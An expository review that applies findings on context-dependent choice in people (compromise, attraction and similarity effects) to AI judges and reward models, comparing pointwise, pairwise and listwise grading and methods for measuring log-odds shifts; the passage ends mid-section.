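# Context-dependent preferences in AI graders and reward models

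## Context effects in human choice and the graders that might share them

A context-dependent preference is a preference between two options that changes with the other options on offer. Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied such preferences in people for about half a century, mostly through choices among products that differ in price and quality. AI graders might also have them. These are models that score, compare or rank answers, usually answers from another language model. Some graders are judges, which are language models prompted to grade answers in words, letters or numbers. Others are reward models, which developers train on preference data to score answers.

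Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue, and a judge has to pick the better of two answers, a single sentence and a paragraph explaining how air scatters light. Over many runs, the judge picks each about half the time. When a third answer is added, a full page with the scattering formula and its derivation, the judge picks the paragraph more than twice as often as the sentence. If the paragraph gained because it became the middle option, its win rate depends partly on the other answers, so it isn't a measure of quality alone.

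A menu is the set of options in one choice. A context effect occurs when the relative preference between two options changes because of the other options on the menu.

### Three effects on one pair of products

A shop sells two sets of headphones. The first costs $50 and has a sound rating of 5 out of 10, and the second costs $100 and has a rating of 7. Shoppers' choice between them depends on which other headphones the shop puts beside them.

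If the shop adds a $200 set with a rating of 9, the $100 set becomes the middle option on both price and sound. The compromise effect is the increase in how often buyers choose the $100 set over the $50 set because it is now in the middle.

Suppose the shop instead adds a $110 set with a rating of 6. This set costs more than the $100 set and sounds worse, so a buyer has no reason to choose it over the $100 set. It is not clearly worse than the $50 set, because it sounds better. The attraction effect is the gain in the $100 set's popularity relative to the $50 set when such an option is added. Researchers call the $100 set the target, the $50 set the competitor and the $110 set the decoy. They also call the effect asymmetric dominance, because the target is better than the decoy on both price and sound, while the competitor is better only on price.

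Adding a $102 set with a rating of 7.1 should have the opposite effect. It is as good a buy as the $100 set, so buyers who want better sound split between the two, while most buyers of the $50 set still choose it. This is the similarity effect, in which an added option takes choices mainly from the option it resembles.

The last two additions are much alike but have opposite effects, so exactly how the third option compares with the original two matters a good deal. The compromise effect has a similar complication. Simonson (1989) introduced the effect in *Choice Based on Reasons* and noted that an added extreme option also competes with the middle option, whose raw share may therefore rise or fall. He predicted only that the middle option would gain relative to the other original option.

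### Luce's choice rule, IIA and regularity

To say that a preference has shifted, one needs an account of what would happen if it had not. The usual one is a rule that the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Each option i has a positive strength vᵢ, and the probability of choosing it is its share of the total strength on the menu:

P(i) = vᵢ / Σⱼ vⱼ

Divide the probability of option i by the probability of option k. Both have the same sum underneath, so the sum cancels:

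P(i) / P(k) = vᵢ / vₖ

Under the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the odds between two options depend only on their own strengths. *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute-Balance Effects in Choice* (Chernev, 2004) describes this as a new option taking its share from the existing options in proportion to the shares they had.

Luce's rule also implies a weaker condition called regularity, which says that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. This follows because a new option makes the denominator larger. As Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025) explain in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, any violation of regularity also violates IIA, but IIA can fail while regularity holds. Suppose two options are each chosen 50% of the time, and a third is added that takes 20%. IIA requires the original two to fall to 40% each. A result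 of 50% and 30% violates only IIA, while 55% and 25% violates both conditions.

Violating IIA is not always a mistake. Kruis, Maris and colleagues (2019), in *The physics of (ir)rational choice*, retell an example from the economist Gérard Debreu. A listener chooses a Debussy recording over a Beethoven recording with probability 3/5, so Luce's rule can give them strengths of 3 and 2. If a second, equally good recording of the same Beethoven symphony is added, the rule lowers the probability of choosing Debussy to 3/(3 + 2 + 2) = 3/7. The listener would now be more likely to choose Beethoven than Debussy, only because there are two versions of the Beethoven. Most people expect Debussy to stay at 3/5 and the two Beethoven recordings to split the rest, a similarity effect that violates IIA but is sensible here. Transport economists make the same point with red and blue buses.

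In group data, the odds between two options can also shift without anyone changing their preferences. Suppose 50 of 100 shoppers prefer X and 50 prefer Y. If 20 of those who prefer Y like a new option Z even more, the shares become 50 for X, 30 for Y and 20 for Z, and the odds between X and Y go from even to 5 to 3. Fixed rankings cannot break regularity, however, because a shopper who ranks X above Y has no reason to switch to Y when Z is added. A rise in an option's raw share is therefore stronger evidence of a context effect than a shift in the odds, but it is harder to obtain.

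### The classic experiments

The best-known demonstration of the compromise effect is a study of cameras in *Choice in Context* (Simonson and Tversky, 1992). Students saw pictures and descriptions from a shop catalogue. One group of 106 chose between two Minoltas, priced at $169.99 and $239.99. A second group of 115 could also choose a third Minolta, at $469.99.

| Camera | Share with two on the menu | Share with three on the menu |
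|---|---|---|
| $169.99 | 50% | 22% |
| $239.99 | 50% | 57% |
| $469.99 | not offered | 21% |

Among people who chose one of the two cheaper cameras, the share choosing the middle one rose from 50% to 72% (p < .01), so the odds in its favour went from even to about 2.6 to 1. This is good evidence against IIA. The middle camera's share of all choices also rose, from 50% to 57%, which would violate regularity if the rise were real. But Simonson and Tversky did not test that rise, and with groups of this size seven points is only about one standard error, so the evidence against regularity is very weak.

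Fixed rankings explained the shift in the odds for the 100 shoppers, but they can hardly explain it for the cameras. The most expensive camera would have had to draw its buyers from people who otherwise wanted the cheapest, rather than from people who already wanted something better. Simonson and Tversky make this argument precise with the betweenness inequality: if everyone picks the option they value most, then under plausible conditions a new extreme option should reduce the middle option's share proportionally more than the share of the option at the far end. In the camera study, the cheapest camera instead lost proportionally more than the middle one.

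Simonson's earlier data show the same pattern when the range of options shifts. One group chose among calculators with 8, 16 and 24 functions, where more functions came with a higher chance of a defect; another chose among calculators with 16, 24 and 32. Of the people who picked either the 16-function or the 24-function model, 51% chose the 16-function model when it was in the middle and 37% when it was at the edge. Beauchamp and colleagues later used the same kind of shift to change which option was in the middle. Simonson also tested the effect of listing an extreme option that nobody could choose, which could therefore affect choices only through comparison. Given a 12-hour calculator battery and a 14-hour one that was more likely to corrode, 57% of people chose the 12-hour battery. Its share was 66% when the menu also listed an unavailable 10-hour battery, and 40% when the unavailable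 battery lasted 16 hours.

An option does not always gain from being in the middle. In Simonson and Tversky's sample, 51% of people chose a $39.99 cassette player and 49% chose one at $149.99. When a $64.99 player was added, the cheapest fell to 9% while the most expensive kept 43%. People avoided the extreme of low quality but were fairly untroubled by the extreme of high price, a pattern Simonson and Tversky call polarization. Chernev found a different exception when products were rated on two scales of the same kind. People favoured the product with equal ratings on both, even if it was at one end of the range. The middle option took 44% of choices when no product had equal ratings and 21% when one of its neighbours did. For a grader that rates accuracy and clarity out of ten, an answer's position among the options may therefore be the wrong thing to look at.

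The attraction effect was reported earlier, by Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*. At the time, Luce considered regularity the only general property of choice probabilities that no data had contradicted. Huber and colleagues asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and television sets, each with two attributes. The share choosing one car over its rival rose from 44% without a decoy to 66% with a decoy that was worse than that car but not worse than the rival. The effect was much smaller within individuals. Two weeks later, 93 of the students repeated the task without the decoys, and the share choosing the option the decoy was meant to favor was 53%, compared with 56% when the decoy was present. Huber and colleagues attribute the small difference to students' tendency to repeat their earlier answers. That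 is plausible, but it means the more direct test of whether a decoy changes a person's choice gave the weaker evidence.

### Why a middle or dominating option gains

Simonson and Tversky explain the compromise effect by loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a disadvantage more heavily than an equal advantage. Suppose three options have quality and cheapness of (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1), and each unit of advantage counts +1 and each unit of disadvantage −2. When only the first two are offered, each has one unit of advantage and one of disadvantage, so they tie at −1. When all three are offered, the middle option gets −1 against each extreme, for a total of −2. Each extreme gets −1 against the middle and −2 against the other extreme, for a total of −3, so the middle option wins. If loss aversion applies to quality but not to price, the same reasoning yields polarization.

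Simonson had earlier proposed that people who cannot tell which option they prefer choose the one they can most easily justify. A middle option is easy to defend to someone whose priorities are unknown, and so is an option that is clearly better than another available option. In his experiments, both effects tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choices to others. This explanation could also apply to AI judges, which often write out their reasons before giving a verdict, but that is only a hypothesis.

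Another possible explanation is that choosing the middle is reasonable. *Extending Compromise Models* describes a 1997 proposal by Zettelmeyer and co-authors that buyers are unsure how much quality they want but have a fair idea of how their tastes compare with other people's, so they use the menu to infer what the market offers and what others like. A buyer with average tastes then does well to pick the middle. However, the effect still appeared when Simonson and Tversky repeated the camera study with people who had all looked over the same five cameras beforehand. The menu gave these people no new information about which products existed, but they could still have inferred something from the seller's decision to offer those cameras and not others.

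Simonson and Tversky explain the attraction effect by the contrast between trade-offs. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, give the example of three cars: one gets 25 miles per gallon and costs $25,000, the second gets 35 for $35,000, and the third gets 36 for $42,000. Moving from the first to the second costs $1,000 per extra mile per gallon, while moving from the second to the third costs $7,000, which makes the second car look like a bargain. Huber and colleagues had listed other possible explanations, including that people may think the decoy is popular and so favour products similar to it. Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993), in *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect*, found support for this explanation in choices of beer, cars and television sets. The decoy's perceived popularity was one of seven variables that accounted for much of the effect's size.

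Rath and colleagues describe a simpler mechanism, a count of pairwise wins. The target beats the decoy, while the competitor ties with both, so the target leads by one win to none. If the competitor also beats the decoy, the target and competitor have one win each and the effect disappears.

### When the attraction effect appears

That last condition matters because the attraction effect is fragile. Frederick and colleagues ran 19 studies in which people could see, taste or otherwise judge at least one attribute without a number, and they found the effect in none of them. For example, adding a half-strength grape Kool-Aid as a decoy lowered the share of the target, the normal grape drink, from 53% to 39%. Raw shares are a severe test, since even an unpopular decoy takes something from the target. But even when the shares they report are used to compare the target with the competitor alone,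 the target gained in only six or seven of the 19 studies.

Their experiments with gambles isolate the cause better. People chose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516, with or without a decoy that offered a 23% chance of $507. When the probabilities appeared as numbers, the decoy doubled the share of people choosing the riskier gamble from 14% to 28%. When they appeared as shaded areas on a wheel, the share went from 24% to 26%. The gambles were the same in both formats, so the difference came from how the probabilities were presented.

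Frederick and colleagues concluded that the effect may be limited to stylized tables of numbers, and they could not replicate the few earlier successes with richer materials, including Simonson and Tversky's. Huber and others replied in 2014 that the effect needs certain conditions, in particular that people can detect the dominance and do not already strongly prefer one of the two main options. Simonson similarly told Lee (2014), who wrote for Stanford's business school, that the effect still applied, with caveats. But Rath and colleagues recount that Trendl and others met all of Huber's conditions in a 2021 study of films and measured an effect of zero.

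Rath and colleagues think the attraction effect requires a decoy that is worse than the target but not worse than the competitor. Much of the dispute over visual stimuli concerns studies that ask people to pick the largest rectangle. Suppose the 10 by 5 rectangle is the target and the 5 by 10 rectangle is the competitor. A 10 by 4 decoy is worse than only the target if people compare widths and heights separately, but if they judge area, it is worse than both, at 40 against 50. In their experiments, star shapes produced a strong asymmetry when people compared them two at a time, and a clear attraction effect when people saw all three. Rectangles produced a weaker asymmetry and, in a triangular layout, no overall effect. This is the most convincing explanation of the mixed results so far, though it rests largely on simple shapes.

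Written answers probably resemble the rectangles more than the tables of prices. A grader that judges overall quality may rank a poor answer below all the others, in which case the human evidence gives little reason to expect an attraction effect.

### Judges, reward models and the Bradley-Terry model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard use of a reward model in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a reward model on them. Finally, they sample new answers from the language model, rate them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones.

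To get from preferences to scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring one answer to another (the logarithm of the odds) equal the difference between their scores. If answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the scores are 1.2 and 0.9, the difference is 0.3 and the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.74) = 0.57. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the preferences in the data.

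This is Luce's rule for a menu of two, with strength equal to e raised to the score. The strengths here are 3.32 and 2.46, which again give A a probability of 3.32 / 5.78 = 0.57. Adding a third answer with a score of 1.0 lowers the probabilities for A and B to 0.39 and 0.29, but the odds between them stay at 1.35 to 1 because the model has no term through which the third answer could change them. In *Learning Choice Functions*, Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2019) make the general point for machine learning that a function that scores each option independently of the others can only produce choices that are independent of context. To represent context effects, they use a function with two inputs, the option and the rest of the menu. A judge that reads several answers in one prompt has both inputs available, but it takes an experiment to find out whether it uses the second.

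Whether graders share these context effects matters because people act on what graders prefer. A developer may generate several answers and keep only the one with the highest grade, so a preference for middle options can decide what a user sees. In training, grades shape the model's later answers. Lambert cautions that a reward is at best a proxy for what developers want and that optimizing for it can go too far. A small but consistent preference can therefore have more influence than its size in any one comparison would suggest.

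## Choosing a grading format: which graders can show a context effect

A grader can react to other answers only if it reads them. Pointwise graders read one answer at a time, pairwise graders read two together, and listwise graders read three or more. The format therefore limits which context effects are possible. It also affects accuracy and cost, so the format that rules out context effects isn't always the best one.

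### Scoring one answer at a time

The standard reward model is pointwise. It reads a prompt followed by one answer, and a final layer converts its internal representation of that text into a number (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *RRC*). Training uses pairs of answers and the Bradley-Terry model, but the trained model scores each answer alone, giving answer A to prompt x the score r(x, A).

In the earlier example, A scored 1.2 and B scored 0.9, and adding a third answer, C, left the odds between them unchanged. The same holds however complicated the function r is, because C is not an input when r scores A or B. Independent scoring therefore satisfies IIA, and adding answers to the menu cannot produce a compromise, attraction or similarity effect in such a model.

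A pointwise model can still appear to have a compromise effect. If it gives its highest scores to answers of medium length, it will choose the paragraph about the blue sky over both the single sentence and the full page. But it will also choose the paragraph over the sentence when the page is absent, so the preference doesn't depend on which other answers are offered. The model may still have learned that preference from people who saw the alternatives when they labelled answers.

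The argument assumes that the score depends only on the prompt and the answer, which isn't true of every grader that outputs one score per answer. The grader in *IRPM* (2026) writes a critique and then a score, sampling both at random, so A and B may swap places between two runs whether or not C has been added. C could also affect the scores of A and B if a grader wrote its criteria after reading every answer, because C could change those criteria. The pointwise grader in *CE-RM* (2026) instead applies one set of criteria, based on the user's query, to all the answers.

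Some scores are also based on a comparison. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe a common method in which an answer's reward is the probability that a grader prefers it to a reference answer from the model in training. Adding C to the group doesn't change the scores of A and B as long as the reference stays the same, but a new reference could change which of the two ranks higher.

### Comparing two answers

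A pairwise judge reads only answers A and B and picks the better one, so a third answer, C, cannot influence its choice. The three standard context effects are all changes in the choice between A and B when a third option is added, so testing for them needs a grader that reads at least three answers in one prompt.

Pairwise verdicts can miss a compromise effect entirely. Under the scoring rule in Simonson and Tversky's loss-aversion example, the options (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1) tie in every pair. Losses count double, so each extreme scores 2 − 4 = −2 against the other. A judge that followed this rule would still choose the middle option from the full menu.

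However, pairwise verdicts can show that no single score per answer explains a judge's preferences. In the Bradley-Terry model, log-odds are differences between scores, so they must add up to zero around a loop:

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0

Suppose a judge's preferences form a cycle, so that it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60% of the time. Each preference has log-odds of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, and the three add up to about 1.22 instead of zero, so no set of scores fits them.

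A judge's preferences can form a cycle when the weight it gives an attribute depends on which two answers it compares. Suppose a judge prefers the more accurate answer, unless the two are within one point on accuracy, in which case it prefers the clearer one. Let A have accuracy 7 and clarity 5, B have 6 and 7, and C have 5 and 9. The judge prefers B to A and C to B because they are clearer, but prefers A to C because A is two points more accurate.

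In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) looked for cycles in verdicts on UltraFeedback, a public dataset with several answers to each prompt. They found inconsistent preferences in 10.8% of samples with Llama-3-8B as the judge and in 7.6% with the larger Llama-3-70B. Some of these may come from inconsistent decisions on close calls, since a judge that flipped a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples.

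### Ranking three or more

A listwise judge has C in its prompt when it compares A with B, so all three standard effects are possible. Tripathi and colleagues tested whether the third answer influences that comparison, using the same dataset and the same two models. They had each model rank answers A, B and C, then replaced C with D and checked whether the order of A and B reversed.

| Judge | Reversals with A and B first in the prompt | Reversals with C or D first |
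|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

This tests IIA in graders directly, but it had no baseline for how often the order reverses when the menu stays the same. The higher rate in the right-hand column may mean that the third answer has more influence when the judge reads it first, or that judges are less consistent about answers that come later in the prompt. The researchers did not choose C and D to be extremes, decoys or near-copies, so the reversals can't be attributed to any of the three effects.

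Developers can also create a context effect when they combine pairwise verdicts into a ranking. In one method from Wang, Zhu and colleagues, a judge compares every pair in a group several times, the majority decides each pair, and an answer's reward is proportional to the number of others it beats. Suppose the judge prefers A to B by three votes to two, B to C by five to none, and C to A by five to none. The method resolves cycles like this one by accepting the most lopsided verdicts first and overruling any that conflict with them, which puts B first, C second and A last. Without C, A would have ranked above B, so adding C reverses their order even though the judge's verdict on that pair is unchanged.

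Counting wins can also produce an attraction effect if the judge may declare ties. A decoy that loses to A and ties with B gives A an extra win, and Rath and colleagues proposed the same mechanism for people. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also offer a method that compares each answer with a small set of anchor answers. As long as the anchors stay fixed, other answers in the group don't affect how A and B compare with the anchors.

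### When only the training signal changes

Training can respond to a third answer even if the grader does not. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning method, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's mean. The result is called the answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

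Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. As *GRRM* (2026) points out, an answer gains only if it beats the group's average, whatever its absolute score. Take the same A and B, with rewards of 1.2 and 0.9, and add an answer C with a reward of 0:

| Answer | Reward | Advantage without C | Advantage with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | +1.00 | +0.98 |
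| B | 0.9 | −1.00 | +0.39 |
| C | 0 | not in the group | −1.37 |

The mean falls from 1.05 to 0.70, so training now encourages B, which it previously discouraged. The grader's preference does not change, because A and B keep their rewards and A is still ahead by 0.3. Subtracting a mean and dividing by a positive number cannot change the order of the answers.

B has also become the middle answer by score, so someone who saw only the advantages might mistake the change for a compromise effect. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs the raw rewards. If the difference between A's and B's raw rewards is the same with and without C, only the training signal has changed. With a listwise grader, C could change both the raw rewards and the mean.

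The signal also depends on how much the sampled answers in a group differ. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) notes that advantages vanish when they are too alike, which stalls learning.

### Pointwise against pairwise accuracy

Studies disagree about whether pointwise scoring is also the most accurate format. If it were, it would be the obvious choice. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) compared several judges with human labels on two datasets. MT-Bench contains ordinary answers from language models, with 1,131 human judgements. LLMBar-Adversarial contains 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but departs from it. The table gives each judge's agreement with the human labels.

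| Judge | Ordinary answers, pointwise | Ordinary answers, pairwise | Adversarial answers, pointwise | Adversarial answers, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52% | 61% | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 67% | 78% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 55% | 68% | 83% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 69% | 88% | 86% |

Pairwise judging did better on ordinary answers and worse on adversarial ones, though the adversarial gap was small for GPT-4o. Jeong and colleagues also read the explanations behind 100 wrong pairwise verdicts and found that 64 correctly described the flaws in the worse answer, which the judge had chosen anyway. Asking the judge to analyse each answer separately before comparing them raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 36% to 54% but barely changed GPT-4o's.

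Tripathi and colleagues tested how much style affects pairwise and pointwise grading. They recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred, had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering without changing its facts, and asked the judge again. Across four Llama and Qwen judges, the preference flipped in about 35% of pairwise cases and 9% of pointwise ones. In a separate test, answers followed the same formatting instructions equally well and differed only in style, so the correct verdict was a tie. Pointwise scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, while pairwise judges declared ties in 2% to 7%.

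Ties are a much bigger problem when one answer is better. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studied judges that must pick the best of several answers to one prompt. GPT-5 scored answers to 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different values and gave both answers the same score in two-thirds of pairs. Landesberg measured performance as recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random pick that the judge achieves, so random picking gives 0% and always picking the best answer gives 100%.

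On 7,000 pairs, GPT-5's recovery was 21% with pointwise scores and 61% when it compared the two answers directly, and ties fell from 60% to 4%. In 3,662 of these pairs, the pointwise scores tied although the reference scores differed. On those pairs, direct comparison nearly always picked a winner and was right 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could therefore often tell which answer was better, but its pointwise scores were too coarse to show it.

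This advantage disappeared in a stricter test that had judges compare all six pairs of four answers. GPT-4.1 mini's recovery was 26% pointwise and 12% pairwise on 100 prompts, and GPT-5's was 80% and 69% on 40 prompts. The pairwise method also used more than twice as many tokens. But GPT-5's pointwise recovery was only 21% in the main study, so the 40 prompts were probably unusual or the two tests differed in some other important way. These results are therefore weak evidence against pairwise judging.

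### Why the studies disagree

Most of these results make sense if putting two answers side by side magnifies small differences between them. This helps grading when the differences reflect quality, as they often do in ordinary answers, but hurts it when the most noticeable difference is misleading (as in the adversarial pairs) or irrelevant (as in the rewritten answers).

Pointwise judges may also seem more resistant to style than they are, because a coarse score can hide a bias. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, found an example in judges of recorded speech. One judge gave identical scores to a clip and a louder copy, but preferred the louder copy when it compared the two. All five pairwise judges they tested favoured louder clips, though the bias was modest, with an average preference of 58%. Speech judges may also differ from text judges.

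Averaging a judge's possible scores can make pointwise grading less coarse. A judge assigns a probability to every score on its scale, and developers usually keep only the most likely one. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) instead averaged all the scores, weighted by probability. If two answers both have 7 as their most likely score, but the first has more probability on 8 and the second has more on 6, the first gets the higher average. With Llama-3.1-8B as a pointwise judge that gave no written reasoning, averaging raised accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of human preferences, from 72% to 79%. The judge still read only one answer at a time, so there was no risk of menu effects.

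The better format also depends on the strength of the judge. In the same experiments, GPT-4o was more accurate on RewardBench when it compared answers (90.5%) than when it scored them pointwise (88.0%), while smaller models often did better pointwise. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that only a capable judge can make good use of a second answer. They tested models from 2024, so current small models may not fit this pattern.

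None of these studies isolates a context effect in the strict sense. Going from pointwise to pairwise grading adds a second answer, but it also changes the instructions and the form of the verdict. The studies suggest that a judge may weigh an attribute such as assertiveness differently when it has another answer to compare, which makes it more plausible that a third answer could also affect its judgment.

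### Groupwise graders in current training

Researchers have begun to use comparisons within groups to train language models. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write research reports. For each query, the model wrote eight reports, and a larger model judged them in a knockout tournament. Depending on the version, the judge compared two reports at a time and advanced one, or read four together and advanced two. The researchers shuffled the reports and repeated the tournament up to eight times, and reports earned points for every round they won. The points, rescaled within the group, became the rewards for GRPO.

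The four-report version is a listwise grader used for training, so all three standard effects could influence its rewards. Whether a report advances may depend on which three others the shuffle groups it with. Repeating the tournament averages over different groupings, but it won't remove a bias towards reports that usually fall in the middle of their group. The main experiments compare the trained models, so they do not show whether the judge has this bias.

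Yang and colleagues also measured how much computation each format takes. Pointwise grading of n answers takes n calls to the judge, while comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2, or n(n − 1) if the judge sees each pair in both orders. The figures below are for eight reports, with tournaments that compare two reports at a time.

| Reward | Judge calls per query | Training time | Score after the first pass through the data |
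|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, average of five methods | 8 | 11 hours | 39.0 |
| All pairs | 28 | 89 hours | 46.3 |
| One tournament | 7 | 60 hours | 42.4 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 68 hours | 52.3 |
| Four tournaments | 28 | 73 hours | 46.3 |

A single tournament needed one call fewer than pointwise grading but took five times as long, so the number of calls clearly isn't all that determines how long grading takes. The scores also give limited evidence because each comes from one training run. Going from three tournaments to four lowered the score by six points, which suggests a lot of random variation. The same model was also the judge in both training and this evaluation, which may favour methods that fit its preferences. After the second pass through the data, the best pointwise method scored 50.7 and the all-pairs method 50.6, though the best tournament version reached 55.1.

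Other work from 2026 supports both comparative and pointwise grading. Yang and colleagues modelled their all-pairs reward on ArenaRL, another system that ranks answers through tournaments. Wang, Zhu and colleagues report that a model trained with rewards from rankings scored 41.3% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8% when the judge's probabilities were used as rewards. But *CE-RM* reports that its small pointwise grader beat much larger pairwise ones at picking the best of several answers and led to better results in training. Pointwise graders are therefore still a serious option for developers who want to rule out menu effects.

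| Format | Effects it can show | Test it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, fixed score | None from the menu, though it may have learned a general preference for moderate answers | Confirm that the scores of A and B stay the same when C is added, then check the training labels for context effects |
| Pointwise, sampled score | None from the menu, but random variation can reorder A and B | Score each answer many times and compare the averages |
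| Pairwise | Cycles, and attribute weights that depend on the rival answer | Compare all pairs among three answers, in both orders and repeatedly |
| Pairwise verdicts combined into a ranking | Changes in the order of A and B caused by the method of combination | Keep the verdict on A and B fixed and recompute the ranking with and without C |
| Listwise or groupwise | Compromise, attraction and similarity effects | Keep A and B fixed, vary the third answer, and rotate the order in the prompt |
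| Any of these, followed by GRPO | The effects of the format itself, plus a training signal that moves with the group mean | Compare the raw rewards of A and B before looking at their advantages |

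## Measuring a shift and ruling out other causes

To test for a context effect, an experimenter asks a listwise judge to choose between answers A and B many times, adds a third answer C, and checks whether the preference between A and B has changed, repeating this over many prompts. Chance, the order of the answers, earlier messages and careless averaging can all produce a change that looks like a context effect, so most of the design is meant to rule them out.

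### The log-odds shift

The preference between A and B on a given menu is the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B:

L(menu) = ln [P(A on that menu) / P(B on that menu)]

The log-odds shift is the change in this number when C joins the menu:

ΔL = L(A, B, C) − L(A, B)

Under Luce's rule the shift is zero. A positive shift means that A has gained on B.

In the blue-sky example, the judge split evenly between a paragraph and a single sentence. Suppose that when the full page is added as an option, the judge picks the paragraph 44% of the time, the sentence 20% and the page 36%. The paragraph's raw share has fallen by six points, but its odds against the sentence have risen from 1 to 2.2, a log-odds shift of ln 2.2 − ln 1 = 0.79. Raw shares are misleading because they mix a third option's own appeal with its effect on the preference between the other two. In Simonson and Tversky's camera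 study, the log-odds shift towards the middle camera was about 0.95.

A shift of 0.79 is equivalent to adding 0.79 to the paragraph's score in the Bradley-Terry model. The effect of a shift on the share of choices depends on the starting odds. A shift of 0.3 raises A's share of the choices between A and B from 50% to 57%, but from 95% to only 96%.

An experimenter can estimate the probabilities by counting choices over repeated runs or, if the provider reveals them, by reading the model's probabilities for the options. With either method, a probability of zero makes the log-odds infinite. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, had this problem with Jev, a hosted classifier that rounds its probabilities to the nearest 0.01. They added 0.005 to both probabilities before taking the ratio, then repeated the analysis with 0.01 to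 check that the amount added made no difference. They also measured shifts only on items where both labels had a probability of at least 5%, because log-odds are unreliable when a preference is nearly certain.

### Why reversals miss most shifts

A simpler but stricter measure is how often adding C changes the preferred answer, because it counts only shifts that take the preference past 50%. If a judge prefers A to B 70% of the time, a log-odds shift of 0.3 towards B lowers that to 63%, so the judge still prefers A. Rajput and colleagues found that adding one unrelated label moved the log-odds by 0.20 or more but changed the top choice on only about one item in twenty.

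Reversals also happen by chance, so the experimenter has to subtract the rate at which the judge contradicts itself on an unchanged menu. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) did this for changes in a judge's instructions. Outcomes differed between two sets of instructions on 41.6% of prompts. On identical reruns, the judge changed 21.2% of outcomes with one set and 5.6% with the other. Subtracting the average of these two rates, 13.4%, leaves an excess of 28.2 percentage points.

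A little algebra shows how insensitive this measure is. Let p be the probability that the judge favours A over B on one menu, and q the probability on the other. Single runs on the two menus disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs on the same menu disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these two rates from the first leaves

excess = (p − q)²

If C raises A's share of the choices between A and B from 60% to 70%, the log-odds shift is 0.44, which is fairly large. The excess is only (0.1)², or one percentage point, and an experiment would need very many prompts to distinguish it from zero.

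### How often judges contradict themselves

Developers usually try to make a judge repeatable by fixing the model version and setting the temperature to zero, which minimizes randomness in its word choice, but this often isn't enough. Yorke had a fixed version of GPT-4.1 compare the same two answers to each of 500 prompts, in both orders, at temperature zero. When Yorke reran the test unchanged, the result changed between win, tie and loss for 21.2% of prompts. The overall score moved by only about one point because changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out.

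The rate depends heavily on the instructions. It was 18% to 21% when the judge reasoned before its verdict and 2% to 7% when it gave only the verdict. The short, verdict-only prompts also left out other instructions and produced many more ties, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

How often verdicts change between identical runs also varies by judge. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) reran four judges ten times at temperature zero. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped between 5% and 10%. Ayyagari suspects tiny rounding differences that arise when cloud servers process requests in batches, but did not test this. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) reports a higher figure, with an average of 13.6% of verdicts going against the majority over 50 runs at the default temperature. But Yagubyan shuffled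 the order of the answers between runs, so this figure includes the effect of any position preference as well as chance. The study also covered only 29 questions and two judges.

Most contradictions occur on close calls. In Yorke's reruns, the outcome changed on 43% of prompts where the judge had called a tie and about 5% of those where it had a clear preference. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar result for Jev, which judged whether answers met a set of criteria. Over five passes on one dataset, about 3% of its verdicts changed, all in cases where its average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6. An LLM judge in the same paper gave matching verdicts on 71 of 82 repeated cases.

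Judges are noisiest on close calls, which are also the cases an experimenter most wants to study, because a third answer can most easily tip the choice there. This noise casts doubt on the reversals that Tripathi and colleagues found when they replaced the third answer in a ranking, since rates of 7% to 17% are within the range that judges can produce when nothing has changed.

### Removing noise from the size of a shift

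If C has no effect, random errors raise the measured shift on some prompts and lower it on others, so the average shift is close to zero. But real effects can also cancel in an average, for example if C's effect is +0.3 on half the prompts and −0.3 on the other half. Measuring the typical size of these effects requires ignoring the sign of each shift, and then the random errors no longer cancel.

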